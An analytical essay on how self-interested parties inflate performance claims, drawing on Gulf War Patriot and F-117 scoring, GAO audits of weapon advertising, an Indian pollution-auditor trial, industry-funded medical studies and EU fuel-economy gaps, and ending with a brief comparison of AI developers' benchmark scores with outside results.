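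For its first study, the Army also relied on a spreadsheet that one of its training offices had compiled from telephone calls. In several entries, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched, just as the bomber gunners over Germany had claimed the same fighter several times. Other entries listed a warhead as destroyed although the call notes recorded that a Patriot had diverted the Scud. The officer in charge was not surprised by these errors. He had kept the spreadsheet so that his colleagues could follow events, and had never meant it to be used to measure performance.

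### Who did the scoring

The Patriot Program Office, which managed the missile for the Army, ran both studies. Nine officials from that and related offices worked on the assessment, usually with three to nine people from Raytheon. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. The Army was about to ask for money to improve the Patriot, and supporters of a larger national missile defence were citing the wartime figures, so both the office and the company had much to gain from a high success rate.

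Hildreth found that when sources conflicted or had gaps, the scorers tended to favour sources that suggested a kill. Their first method also had no category for an unknown result, so they had to score even the worst-documented engagement as a success or a failure. In one engagement, though, they recorded a failure when their own data and rules would have allowed them to claim a success. They also withdrew the first study, dropped the spreadsheet and lowered their rates, although they did so while Congress was investigating. General Jay Garner defended the new figures to the House committee, saying that the Army had collected the best data it could in a war and that it knew the Patriot had succeeded, even if it lacked scientific proof.

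Israeli officers had much less confidence in the missile. The Israeli journalist Reuven Pedatzur testified that the officers credited it with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two others, whereas the US Army's rate implied about six successes over Israel. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said on television that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud there. The Israelis used a stricter standard, counting any explosion on the ground as a failure. The Israeli studies were still unpublished in 1999, so outsiders had only officials' accounts of them.

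### Measuring misses from television footage

News crews had filmed many of the engagements from hotel roofs. George Lewis and Theodore Postol, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, realised that they could use the footage to identify large misses, and explained how in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993).

A television camera took 30 frames a second. At the height where most Patriots exploded, a Scud was travelling at a little over two kilometres a second, so it moved about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot's explosion appeared as a bright, stationary ball because the air stopped the hot gas almost at once. Lewis and Postol measured the distance from the ball's centre to the Scud in the first frame that showed the ball, and compared it with the distance the Scud moved between frames.

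The Patriot must have exploded after the previous frame, so the Scud could have moved at most one frame's travel since the explosion. If the gap between the Scud and the explosion was much larger than that, the Patriot had missed. In an engagement over Riyadh on 26 January, the gap was roughly 630 metres, about nine times the Scud's movement between frames. Subtracting a full frame's travel leaves 560 metres, but the pellets needed to be within about 10 metres. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a "clear miss" only if the gap was at least three times the movement between frames, and the average gap was about ten times that movement.

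Lewis and Postol later added more footage, and the physicists' panel reviewed the enlarged set. In 32 attempts against 17 Scuds, the two counted 24 clear misses and eight cases where the ball of light covered the Scud. For those eight, they looked at what came out of the light, followed it down where the camera had done so, and checked for a flash on the ground or a report of heavy damage, without trying to measure a distance. They scored another 12 Scuds in a similar way from less complete footage. Of the 29 engagements, they scored 28 as failures and left one undecided because the Scud might have landed outside the defended area. A few Patriots appeared to have hit a Scud, but Lewis and Postol found no clear case of a destroyed warhead.

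### Objections to the video evidence

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington research institute, told the House committee that the footage would make good interceptions look like misses. Even if a Patriot exploded just in front of the warhead, the Scud would have moved past the explosion by the time the camera took its next frame. He was right about this effect, but it is limited to the distance the Scud travels in one frame, and Lewis and Postol had required three frames' travel.

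He also doubted that flashes on the ground proved that warheads had exploded, since burning fuel or a dud hitting the ground at high speed might also make a flash. Later he suggested that the bright object leading the debris might not be the warhead. The panel tested that idea by checking how fast the objects fell. From about 11 kilometres up, a warhead would reach the ground in about 10 seconds, while a fuel tank or a piece of the missile's body would take 25 to 50. The objects in the videos fell at the speed of a warhead. The Army had reported only four duds in the war, so nearly all the warheads that reached the ground must have exploded. People had also found extensive damage at six of the 18 places where the videos showed a flash.

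Raytheon and the Army both held that news footage could not show whether an engagement had succeeded. Postol had argued in an earlier article that damage in Israel was greater after the Patriots arrived than before, and Robert Stein, a Raytheon engineer, had already published a rebuttal. The increase was too small to rule out chance, but a defence that stopped 96 percent of Scuds should have reduced the damage noticeably. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, made the best case for the Patriot, arguing that dozens of Scuds had come down around inhabited areas without catastrophic damage, so something must have been stopping them. That is some evidence against complete failure, though duds and warheads that fell on open ground would also have kept the damage low.

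The GAO, which had found little support for the Army's figures, also rejected the videos. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) reported experts' objections that a single camera cannot show depth, that news editors might have spliced different engagements together, and that test ranges use faster cameras, which take 120 to 250 frames a second. These problems prevented anyone from measuring a near miss precisely, but Lewis and Postol were looking for misses of hundreds of metres. They had also used unedited tapes where they could get them. The GAO did no technical review of the videos, and some of the people it interviewed had helped to make or test the Patriot.

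### The physicists' review

In 1993, the American Physical Society asked Sullivan and colleagues to look into the technical dispute. They met people from both sides and concluded that the video method was sound, but they did not accept everything Lewis and Postol had written. For example, they calculated that air friction could not have made the Scuds glow as brightly as they did, and thought something must have been burning.

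The panel then compared the Army's count of 18 failures in the whole war with the 28 that Lewis and Postol had found in the engagements they could see. Two of the 28 may have been second recordings of engagements already counted, which would leave 26. The panel also tried counting only the engagements with a flash on the ground or extensive damage. That left 19 failures, one more than the Army's total, even if Patriots had succeeded in all the other 25 engagements. This small margin could disappear if the Army was right that Patriots had deflected two warheads, but Patriots are very unlikely to have succeeded every time the cameras missed the outcome.

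The physicists checked the method but did not measure the tapes, so they could not vouch for each of Lewis and Postol's measurements. They judged that another analyst might score a few engagements differently but would almost certainly find that the Patriot had performed very poorly. One of the six, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had reservations about whether the bright object was the warhead, though he supported the panel's overall conclusions.

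They drew three lessons. The office that buys a weapon and the company that makes it should not be the only ones to study how it performed, however honest and skilled their staff are, because they have too much at stake. Complex weapons should go to war with technical staff whose only job is to collect data, since the crews will be too busy. And the services should treat a weapon's first use in combat as part of its testing, because no test range can fully reproduce a war. Having staff to collect data would have helped the Army even if the Patriot had worked well, because the Army would have had the evidence to prove it.

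### Why 9 percent is not the success rate

The GAO found strong evidence of a kill in 9 percent of engagements, or four of 44. The evidence was strong only where someone had recovered the right piece of wreckage or saved the right radar data. If investigators could have found such evidence for every kill, Patriots destroyed four warheads, a success rate of 9 percent. If they could have found it for only one kill in five, Patriots destroyed about 20, or 45 percent. Nobody knows how often a real kill left evidence that someone collected, so nobody can turn the 9 percent into a success rate. It would be wrong to count the other 40 engagements as failures, just as it was wrong for the Army to count kills without strong evidence.

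The House Committee on Government Operations came close to doing this when it wrote that "a strong case can be made that Patriots hit only 9 percent" of the warheads, though it acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. Hildreth was more careful. He found one claimed kill with credible data at every stage, from the Scud's launch to the search for damage, but wrote that the Army's claims might still prove correct.

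The videos are better evidence of failure because they show what happened in particular engagements. If Lewis and Postol were right about at least 26 failures, the Patriots succeeded against at most 18 of the 44 Scuds, or 41 percent. Reaching 41 percent would require a success in every engagement that Lewis and Postol could not score. The lower limit is 9 percent if all four of the best-supported kills were real, but it is less certain because the House committee had doubts about those kills too.

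Comparing the Army's score for each Scud with the video of the same engagement would show which cases the two sides disagreed about and what evidence each had. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to do a joint study using the Army's secret data. The Defense Department declined, saying that another independent review would add little to what it knew about the Patriot's performance in the war. The scores for individual Scuds were still secret when the panel published its findings in 1999.

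## Weapon makers' statements audited after the 1991 air campaign

The Defense Department would not release its scores for individual Patriot engagements, but it gave the GAO, Congress's auditor, the strike records for most of the other weapons it had used against Iraq. Between 1992 and 1995 the GAO compared those records with what officials and manufacturers had said about their aircraft, bombs and cruise missiles. It published a short summary in 1996, then *Evaluation of the Air Campaign* (GAO, 1997) after the department had declassified about 85 percent of the full report. Of all the wartime studies, this one most resembles a review of AI developers' launch announcements, because the auditors worked from the companies' own advertising.

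### From advertisements to strike records

The auditors took statements by seven manufacturers from annual reports to shareholders, filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, sales brochures, and advertisements in the trade magazine *Aviation Week and Space Technology*. They looked for evidence on each statement in an Air Force research group's database of strikes on 862 targets and in the Defense Intelligence Agency's wartime reports on damage to 432 targets, which drew on photographs, intercepted signals and other intelligence. They also interviewed 108 pilots to hear from the weapons' users directly and not only through official reports.

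All seven manufacturers had made public statements that the evidence did not fully support. But the GAO did not explain how it chose which statements to check, so readers cannot tell from the study what share of the companies' advertising was wrong. Its judgments could also be harsh. General Dynamics had advertised the F-16 fighter with the words "No matter what the weather, day or night", and the auditors objected that cloud and dust interfered with its guided missiles. The objection was only partly fair, because the advertisement mentioned air-to-ground missions but also went on to call the F-16 "the premier dogfighter", a claim about fighting other aircraft.

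### The F-117's 80 percent

Lockheed's F-117 was a stealth aircraft, meaning its design made it hard to detect by radar. It flew only at night and dropped laser-guided bombs. The pilot kept a laser pointed at the target, and the bomb steered towards the reflected light. Lockheed told the auditors that the F-117 had achieved "80 percent direct hits". The Defense Department had given Congress the same rate, based on 1,634 hits from 2,040 bombs.

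The F-117s carried cameras, and analysts in their unit watched the tapes after each night's missions and entered the results in a database. The database listed 1,677 hits, but the GAO found that 535 of them, or 32 percent, lacked supporting video or conflicted with other information.

| Problem with the reported hit | Hits |
|---|---|
| The database gave a distance by which the bomb had missed | 360 |
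| There was no video | 96 |
| The video was faulty or did not show the impact | 69 |
| An analyst's remarks contradicted the hit | 49 |

The rows add up to more than 535 because some hits had two problems. Removing all 535 of these hits lowers the hit rate from 80 percent to about 55 percent, which the GAO treated as the worst case.

The true hit rate was probably well above 55 percent. Most of the doubtful hits (360) were classed as doubtful only because an analyst had recorded how far the bomb landed from its aiming point. In peacetime training, the unit called any miss of more than three feet a gross error, but in the war it counted a hit if the bomb had probably harmed the enemy. Half of the recorded distances were 5 metres or less, close enough for a 2,000-pound bomb to wreck a radar, though it may do little to a concrete bunker. However, the longest distance was 165 metres, and one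 bomb credited as a hit had struck the wrong bunker. If all 360 count as hits and the other doubtful cases do not, the rate is between 70 and 72 percent.

The unit had less excuse for counting the 96 hits with no video, which rested on the pilots' word. In training it would have scored them as misses. It justified the exception by citing the F-117's superior accuracy, but the figures were supposed to establish that accuracy. Air Force analysts were much stricter with the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, crediting its pilots with only one tank for every three they claimed.

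A commander also needs to know how often the aircraft will drop a bomb at all. The unit's database recorded whether it did on every planned strike.

| Result of planned F-117 strike | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather prevented an attack | 412 | 18 percent |
| Pilot turned back for another reason | 140 | 6 percent |
| Aircraft did not take off | 17 | 1 percent |
| Pilot released a bomb | 1,702 | 75 percent |
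| Total | 2,271 | 100 percent |

Pilots released bombs on 75 percent of planned strikes, and 55 to 80 percent of those bombs hit the target. Multiplying the two rates gives a success rate of 41 to 60 percent for planned strikes. This range is approximate because the hit rate is per bomb and some strikes involved two bombs.

Lockheed's 80 percent and the GAO's 60 percent can therefore both be right, because they have different denominators. A planner who used the GAO's figure would still have to adjust it for the next war, because even in a bad winter Iraq had better weather than many places where the Air Force might fight. On average, the cloud base over Baghdad is at or below 3,000 feet 9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at Osan in South Korea and 64 percent in St Petersburg.

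When the Defense Department defended the aircraft, it confused the hit rate for planned strikes with the hit rate for bombs delivered. Commenting on a draft, it agreed that the GAO had corrected an exaggerated figure, but added that two out of every five bombs delivered had been on target, which it called a great advance on earlier bombing. Two in five was the GAO's low estimate for planned strikes. The GAO's low estimate for bombs delivered was more than half, so the department had understated the aircraft's hit rate.

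### Lockheed's other claims for the F-117

Lockheed measured the F-117's contribution against a conveniently broad group of aircraft. It wrote that on the first day F-117s made up less than 2.5 percent of the coalition's tactical force but attacked 31 percent of the targets. The 2.5 percent figure was based on 1,875 aircraft, including fighters that could not bomb ground targets and more than 500 foreign aircraft that never entered Iraq. F-117s made up 16 percent of the American aircraft that could aim and drop laser-guided bombs without help. They made up 32 percent of those that could also carry a bunker-penetrating bomb, so it is not surprising that they attacked about a third of the targets.

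The company also claimed that 30 F-117s had "struck 37 high-value targets" on the first night and caused the collapse of Iraq's air defences. The pilots had orders to attack 37 targets, but the unit's database recorded hits on only 21. Intelligence analysts judged that only two of the 11 air-defence targets they assessed needed no further attack. Another 167 aircraft also attacked air-defence targets that night. On the fifth day, an intelligence summary still called the system "down but not out".

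Lockheed was closer to the truth when it called the F-117 the only aircraft to attack downtown Baghdad. Planners sent F-16s there on the third day as part of a large raid that lost two aircraft. After that they sent only F-117s against targets in the city centre. The GAO objected that other aircraft kept attacking the suburbs, which were just as heavily defended, but that objection concerns the danger more than the accuracy of the claim.

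### "One target, one bomb"

Texas Instruments sold its newest laser guidance system, Paveway III, with the slogan "one target, one bomb", and Defense Department officials adopted the slogan. The GAO selected 20 targets, mostly bunkers, bridges and shelters, that each had a single aiming point. Aircraft had dropped at least two laser-guided bombs on each target, with an average of four and a maximum of ten.

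Some targets may have needed fewer than four bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), an editorial on the GAO's summary, argued that planners often assigned a second bomb as insurance and that the first had probably been enough in many cases. It put the average at 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, compared with 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam. Pilots also attacked some targets again because nobody had told them that earlier strikes had succeeded. One bunker at Tallil airfield took at least seven bombs, although video showed that the third and fourth had already caused the required damage.

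But one bomb was often too few. The department told the auditors that bridges and hardened shelters typically needed more than one, even with a direct hit. Bombs also missed. CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, calculated that laser-guided bombs hit bridges 60 percent of the time. If each bomb independently has a 60 percent chance of hitting, a planner needs four to be at least 95 percent sure of a hit. Four was also the average in the GAO's sample. Fewer than 1 in 14 unguided bombs hit a bridge, so the planner would need at least 41 of them. The laser-guided bomb was therefore a great improvement, even though the slogan was wrong.

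### The Tomahawk's 98 percent

Ships and submarines fired the Tomahawk, a cruise missile, at targets hundreds of miles away. The Defense Department told Congress that the missile's "launching system success rate was 98 percent". This meant that 282 of the 288 Tomahawks the Navy launched had switched from their booster rocket to level flight. A missile that crashed later in its flight would still count as a success. The department reported almost nothing about how many had hit their targets.

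The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in April 1991 that 85 percent of the Tomahawks had hit their targets. But they gave the Tomahawk credit for all the damage even when a bomber had attacked the same aiming point. A later study by CNA and the Defense Intelligence Agency produced a much lower rate, which the Defense Department deleted from the published version of the GAO's report. The department left in a statement that about as many missiles failed to arrive as hit their targets. Since others arrived but missed, the hit rate cannot have been much above half.

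The Los Angeles Times (1992) had already reported a Tomahawk success rate of "slightly more than half", citing people who had seen the classified data. Four years later, Navy Secretary John Dalton told the Senate that the rate was "approaching 60 percent", according to Inside Defense's *Navy Says Fewer Than 60% of Tomahawks Were Successful in Gulf War* (1996). Even these lower figures may be too high, because CNA and the intelligence agency counted a missile as a hit even if it landed in the dirt and only a few fragments damaged the target.

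An average also doesn't show how quickly the missile's performance changed. By CNA's calculation, 80 and 90 percent of the Tomahawks in the first two waves hit their targets, but fewer than half of those in the third wave arrived, apparently because the Iraqis had begun to shoot them down. An earlier GAO report on cruise missiles nonetheless found that the Tomahawk's success rate approached the F-117's, with no pilot at risk, so the Navy had a good case for the weapon without the 98 percent claim.

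### Aircraft for all weathers

McDonnell Douglas advertised that the Tomahawk could be launched in any weather. This was true, but bad weather could impair the optical system the missile relied on to find its target.

The company also described its F-15E as an "all weather" attack aircraft, and Grumman claimed that its A-6 bombers had been destroying targets "in any weather, day or night". Both aircraft could use radar to bomb through cloud, but only with unguided bombs, which were much less accurate. Guided bombs needed infrared sensors and lasers, which cloud, smoke, dust and even humid air could block or weaken. Clouds covered at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the war's 43 days.

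Bombing accuracy depended on a particular combination of aircraft, sensor, bomb and clear sky, much as an AI model's score depends on the harness used to test it. A buyer who read that an aircraft worked in all weather and hit its targets precisely might easily assume that it could hit them precisely in bad weather.

### Officials were no more accurate

The manufacturers' statements were often wrong, but the GAO judged them not appreciably less accurate than statements about the same weapons by Defense Department officials and in department reports. Some companies told the auditors that they had little information and had relied on hearsay. Companies and officials also used each other's claims. Lockheed's 80 percent figure depended on the Air Force's scoring, and officials repeated a Texas Instruments slogan.

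Profit alone therefore cannot explain the exaggeration. But the officials also had something to gain, since the services wanted Congress to pay for more stealth aircraft and guided weapons. The GAO had no comparison group with no stake in the matter, so it could not tell how much self-interest had inflated the claims.

The auditors called the F-117's success rate of 41 to 60 percent "highly effective" and said its accuracy might well have been unprecedented. But they found that the F-111F, an older bomber without stealth, had a better record on 22 targets where both aircraft had dropped the same types of laser-guided bomb. Crews reported hitting the target in 95 percent of F-111F strikes and 79 percent of F-117 strikes.

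Most of the F-111F's advantage over the F-117 in that comparison came from dropping more bombs per strike. A strike counted as a hit if any of its bombs hit, and the F-111F dropped an average of 2.2 bombs per strike, compared with 1.3 for the F-117. If each bomb had an independent chance of hitting, the figures imply that about 74 percent of the F-111F's bombs hit, compared with 70 percent of the F-117's.

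### The Pentagon's rebuttal

According to the GAO's 1996 summary, the Defense Department did not dispute the study's conclusions in its formal comments, but officials were much more critical in public. The Spokesman-Review's *Study Finds Flaws In Costly Weapons* reports that Frederick Frostic, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, called the analysis simplistic because it ignored that the most advanced weapons had faced the toughest defences. In remarks printed by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said it was like rating a professional baseball player and a high-school player as equals because they had the same batting average.

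Their objection applies mainly to the part of the study that ranked aircraft by what happened to their targets. The F-111F had taken part in attacks on 3.2 targets that needed no further attention for every one that did. The ratio was 1.5 for the F-16 and 1.4 for the F-117, which cost far more. The GAO concluded, partly from this evidence, that expensive aircraft were not generally more capable than cheap ones.

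The GAO's ranking was weak. Several types of aircraft had often bombed a target before anyone assessed the damage, and the method gave each type the same credit for the result. Paul Kaminski, the department's head of acquisition, complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the GAO had averaged early strikes against strong defences with later strikes against weaker ones. The GAO acknowledged that it could not separate one weapon's effects from another's. It could match damage reports to strikes for only 357 of the 862 targets, and had no way to know whether those targets were typical. It also put targets in the unsuccessful group when there was too little evidence to confirm success, which is unsafe for the same reason as treating the Patriot's poorly documented engagements as failures.

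Strong defences might explain why F-117s missed some targets on the first night, but not why Lockheed advertised 37 targets struck when the records showed 21. The magazine, published by an association of Air Force supporters, repeated some of the doubtful claims in its editorial. It wrote that air power had destroyed Iraq's command system by dawn on the first day, and that F-117s had attacked more than 40 percent of the strategic targets while flying 2 percent of the combat sorties.

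By April 1992 the Los Angeles Times knew of classified work that put the F-117's success rate at about 60 percent of missions flown, compared with the 90 percent senior officers had claimed. The GAO did not publish its detailed evidence until more than five years later, when Congress was considering whether to buy more B-2 stealth bombers. Representative John Dingell, who had requested the study, complained that taxpayers should not have had to wait years for it.

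### What counted as a destroyed tank in Kosovo

Estimates of Iraq's tank losses depended heavily on what investigators counted. The Central Intelligence Agency studied photographs of 12 Iraqi divisions and attributed the loss of 43 percent of their tanks to aircraft. It counted every tank that had not moved during the air campaign, including any that had broken down or been abandoned. Army investigators examined 163 tanks on the ground and found 145 hits, only 28 of them from the air.

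The same problem caused a public argument after NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in 1999 to drive them out of Kosovo. In June, as the bombing ended, the Pentagon estimated that aircraft had destroyed about 120 tanks. NATO then sent a team to search the ground and compared its findings with pilots' reports, cockpit video and satellite photographs. In September, NATO announced 93 successful strikes on tanks. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that the search team had found only 14 destroyed tanks, and accused the Air Force of a cover-up.

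| What was counted | Tanks |
|---|---|
| Strikes on tanks reported by pilots | 181 |
| Strikes that NATO accepted as successful | 93 |
| Wrecks on the ground, according to NATO | 26 |
| Destroyed tanks on the ground, according to Newsweek | 14 |

NATO accepted a strike if it had good evidence that a weapon had hit a vehicle rather than a decoy. It did not require a wreck, because the Yugoslavs could have towed a damaged tank away and repaired it. Newsweek counted only destroyed tanks that were still there when the search team arrived. The gap between 26 and 14 apparently came from 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air and which NATO had listed with the tanks.

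The pilots' overclaim ratio was 1.9, 7 or 13, depending on the definition. NATO described its figure of 93 as strikes, not destroyed tanks, but many people took it for a count of wrecks. It is probably too high as a count of tanks lost for good, since some tanks survive a hit. The figure of 14 could be too low if the Yugoslavs removed any wrecks.

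## Experiments on who pays the tester

The weapons cases show that many claims were wrong, but not how much of the error came from who did the measuring. For example, nobody had scorers with no stake in the missile assess half the Patriot engagements while the program office and Raytheon, which the Army paid for its analysis, assessed the other half. Many of these cases are also famous because the claim failed, so they are a poor guide to how often claims fail.

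A randomised trial avoids both problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes one on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and left the rest under the old rules, so any large difference that followed between the two groups was very likely due to the change.

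### Auditors chosen by the factories

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories in the trial hired and paid private firms to do the audits. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings to the state's Pollution Control Board.

On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. But a factory could shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. For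 10,000, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The trial made four changes for the 233 factories in the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
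- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the ordinary system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of them without warning the auditors.

### What the auditors reported

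| System | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Re-measured readings within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 percent | 55.7 percent | 28.8 points |
| Changed | 66.9 percent | 61.5 percent | 5.4 points |

Under the ordinary system, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory complying with the law. The new rules cut that share by about 80 percent.

Soot and dust readings suggest that auditors under the ordinary system were making numbers up. They put 73 percent of factories just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it. The colleges found only 19 percent there and 59 percent above the limit. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. An auditor who wrote down a safe number without measuring would overstate pollution at a clean factory as well as understate it at a dirty one. The new rules did not end the practice,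 since auditors in the treatment group still put 39 percent of factories just below the limit, where the colleges found 14 percent.

The auditors' incentives mattered more than their character. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported violations more often under the new rules. The main explanation is therefore not that the new terms attracted more honest firms.

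The treatment factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. The reduction was mainly in waste water, and air pollution did not clearly change. Part of the estimate comes from a few control factories with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. However, the researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had a history of violations.

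Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The Board's penalties probably explain this. The Board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where a factory was up to one and a half times over. An honest report seems to have changed a factory's behaviour only where it expected the Board to act on the report.

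### Which of the four changes mattered

The trial is good evidence that the four changes together made auditors more honest. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because every treated factory got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change on its own, but they found weaker evidence about three of them.

The accuracy bonus has the best support. Pollution readings in the treatment group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This comparison is over time rather than between randomly assigned groups, so something else could have caused the jump. Re-measurement also seems to have helped by itself. When the colleges began checking factories in the control group, auditors who had recently been checked at one of them became more accurate at others in that group.

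Higher pay alone probably did little. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra money either way, but they were more honest only under the new rules. Without checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and continued inventing readings.

The trial doesn't show what random assignment or central payment would achieve separately. The researchers argued that the parts depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors can win work by being known as lenient, even when someone checks a few of their readings. If the fee is fixed but no one checks the readings, a factory can bribe the auditor. The trial therefore supports having someone other than the company choose the tester, pay the tester and check the tester's work, rather than only changing who pays.

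The trial lasted two years, and the researchers warned that the colleges might eventually start to collude with the auditors. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive. The approach depended on auditors and colleges using the same equipment and procedures, which made a large gap between their readings hard to excuse. Some AI evaluators also depend on developers for money or access, but an accuracy bonus would be harder to design for AI evaluators because two careful testers can use different harnesses and get different scores.

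Evidence from finance supports the same conclusion but is only correlational. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of credit ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have the most business at stake.

### Company-funded medical studies

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship, though not from experiments. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. The review combined 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

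Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64 in 100 company-funded studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They could not tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harm, because only four papers had usable data.

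*Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* reports that an earlier version of the review put the ratio for results at 1.24, based on 1,588 studies. The updated figure is similar, which is mildly reassuring, but the update included the earlier papers, so the two estimates are not independent.

Sloppy methods do not explain the difference. The reviewers found that the groups of studies were similar in how well they randomised patients, concealed the next patient's treatment from the staff enrolling them, followed patients up and reported all the planned outcomes. Company-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

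A checklist like this assesses how well researchers carried out a study, but a sponsor can influence the result before or after that stage. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports the reviewers' list of ways to do so, which includes the choice of question, the design, the analysis and the "spin" in the conclusions. A company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's in an otherwise faultless trial. It could also leave a disappointing study unpublished, which a check of the published studies would miss.

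But nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may fund large trials mainly for products that did well in their own early tests, in which case more of those trials should succeed. Cochrane concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is stronger than a correlation can justify. The best evidence against an innocent explanation is that the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies, though this finding comes from only six papers. Picking promising drugs would produce better results, but it would not make authors misdescribe those results.

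A ratio of 1.27 is a reason to read company-funded studies with more care, but it is too small to justify discarding them, since many of their favourable results would presumably have been favourable whoever paid.

### Official fuel figures and the road

European carmakers' fuel figures show how a product can pass an approved test and still perform much worse in use than it did in the test. Before a car goes on sale, a standard laboratory test measures its fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a device that records fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers and national governments collect these records, and the European Environment Agency publishes them. Its latest data cover about 9 million cars.

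The official figure for ordinary cars is moderately too low. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used these records to calculate that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2023 emitted 19 percent more on the road than in the test. The European Commission found gaps of 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesel cars registered in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Drivers who logged their fuel on a German website recorded a smaller gap of 11 to 12 percent. All these gaps are well below the 37 percent reached under the old laboratory test by 2016, so replacing the test helped.

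Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains, are much further from their official figures. Díaz and colleagues found that those registered in 2021 emitted 265 percent more than the test value, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 percent more. The latest official data, which the European Environment Agency (2026) released in September, extend to cars registered in 2024. In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) used these data to calculate that plug-in hybrids averaged 145 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the test. Ordinary cars averaged 169 grams on the road.

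The main cause is the utility factor, the share of driving that the official calculation assumes owners do on electricity. Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the calculation assumes that 85 percent of the driving is electric, the official figure is 0.15 × 160, or 24 grams. An owner who rarely charges the car and does only 10 percent of the driving on electricity will emit 144 grams. This difference would exist even if the laboratory had measured both the engine and the battery perfectly. Real cars are more complicated, because the engine may also start while the battery is charged. T&E's *Still smoking* (2026) attributes the growing gap largely to heavier, more powerful models whose electric motors are too weak.

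National authorities re-test cars already in use, which catches some errors. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907* (2026) records that Sweden found a difference of 6 grams per kilometre in one manufacturer's group of vehicles, after which the European Commission corrected the figures. But repeating the official test would not expose the average gap of 121 grams for plug-in hybrids. A re-test that keeps the same assumption about charging will reproduce the official figure, just as Newport's depth recorder reproduced the torpedo's error.

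The official figures also determine whether carmakers meet the EU's emissions targets. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from new cars with combustion engines fell by 16 percent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that these cars' emissions on the road fell by 1 percent. Nearly all the real progress came from sales of fully electric cars.

These data don't compare testers who have a stake in the result with testers who don't, so they cannot show whether a different tester would have produced better figures. The faulty assumption was part of the EU's own rules, so a carmaker could follow them honestly and still publish a misleading number. But carmakers have an interest in keeping the assumption. The EU tightened it in 2025 and plans to tighten it again in 2027, and the industry's association, ACEA, wants the second correction cancelled (Popa, 2026, *Plug-in hybrids emit six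 times their official rating*).

The first correction may already have led manufacturers to extend their cars' electric range. T&E, which campaigns for electric cars and supports the corrections, found that in upgraded models, the longer range offset three-quarters of the rise in official emissions caused by the correction. The published road data only cover cars registered up to 2024, so they cannot yet show whether owners of the upgraded models drive more on electricity.

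## AI developers' scores and forecasts compared with outside results

Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with the published scores of models from eight developers. It used the best model it had tested from each developer. It found no statistically significant difference for any of them and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

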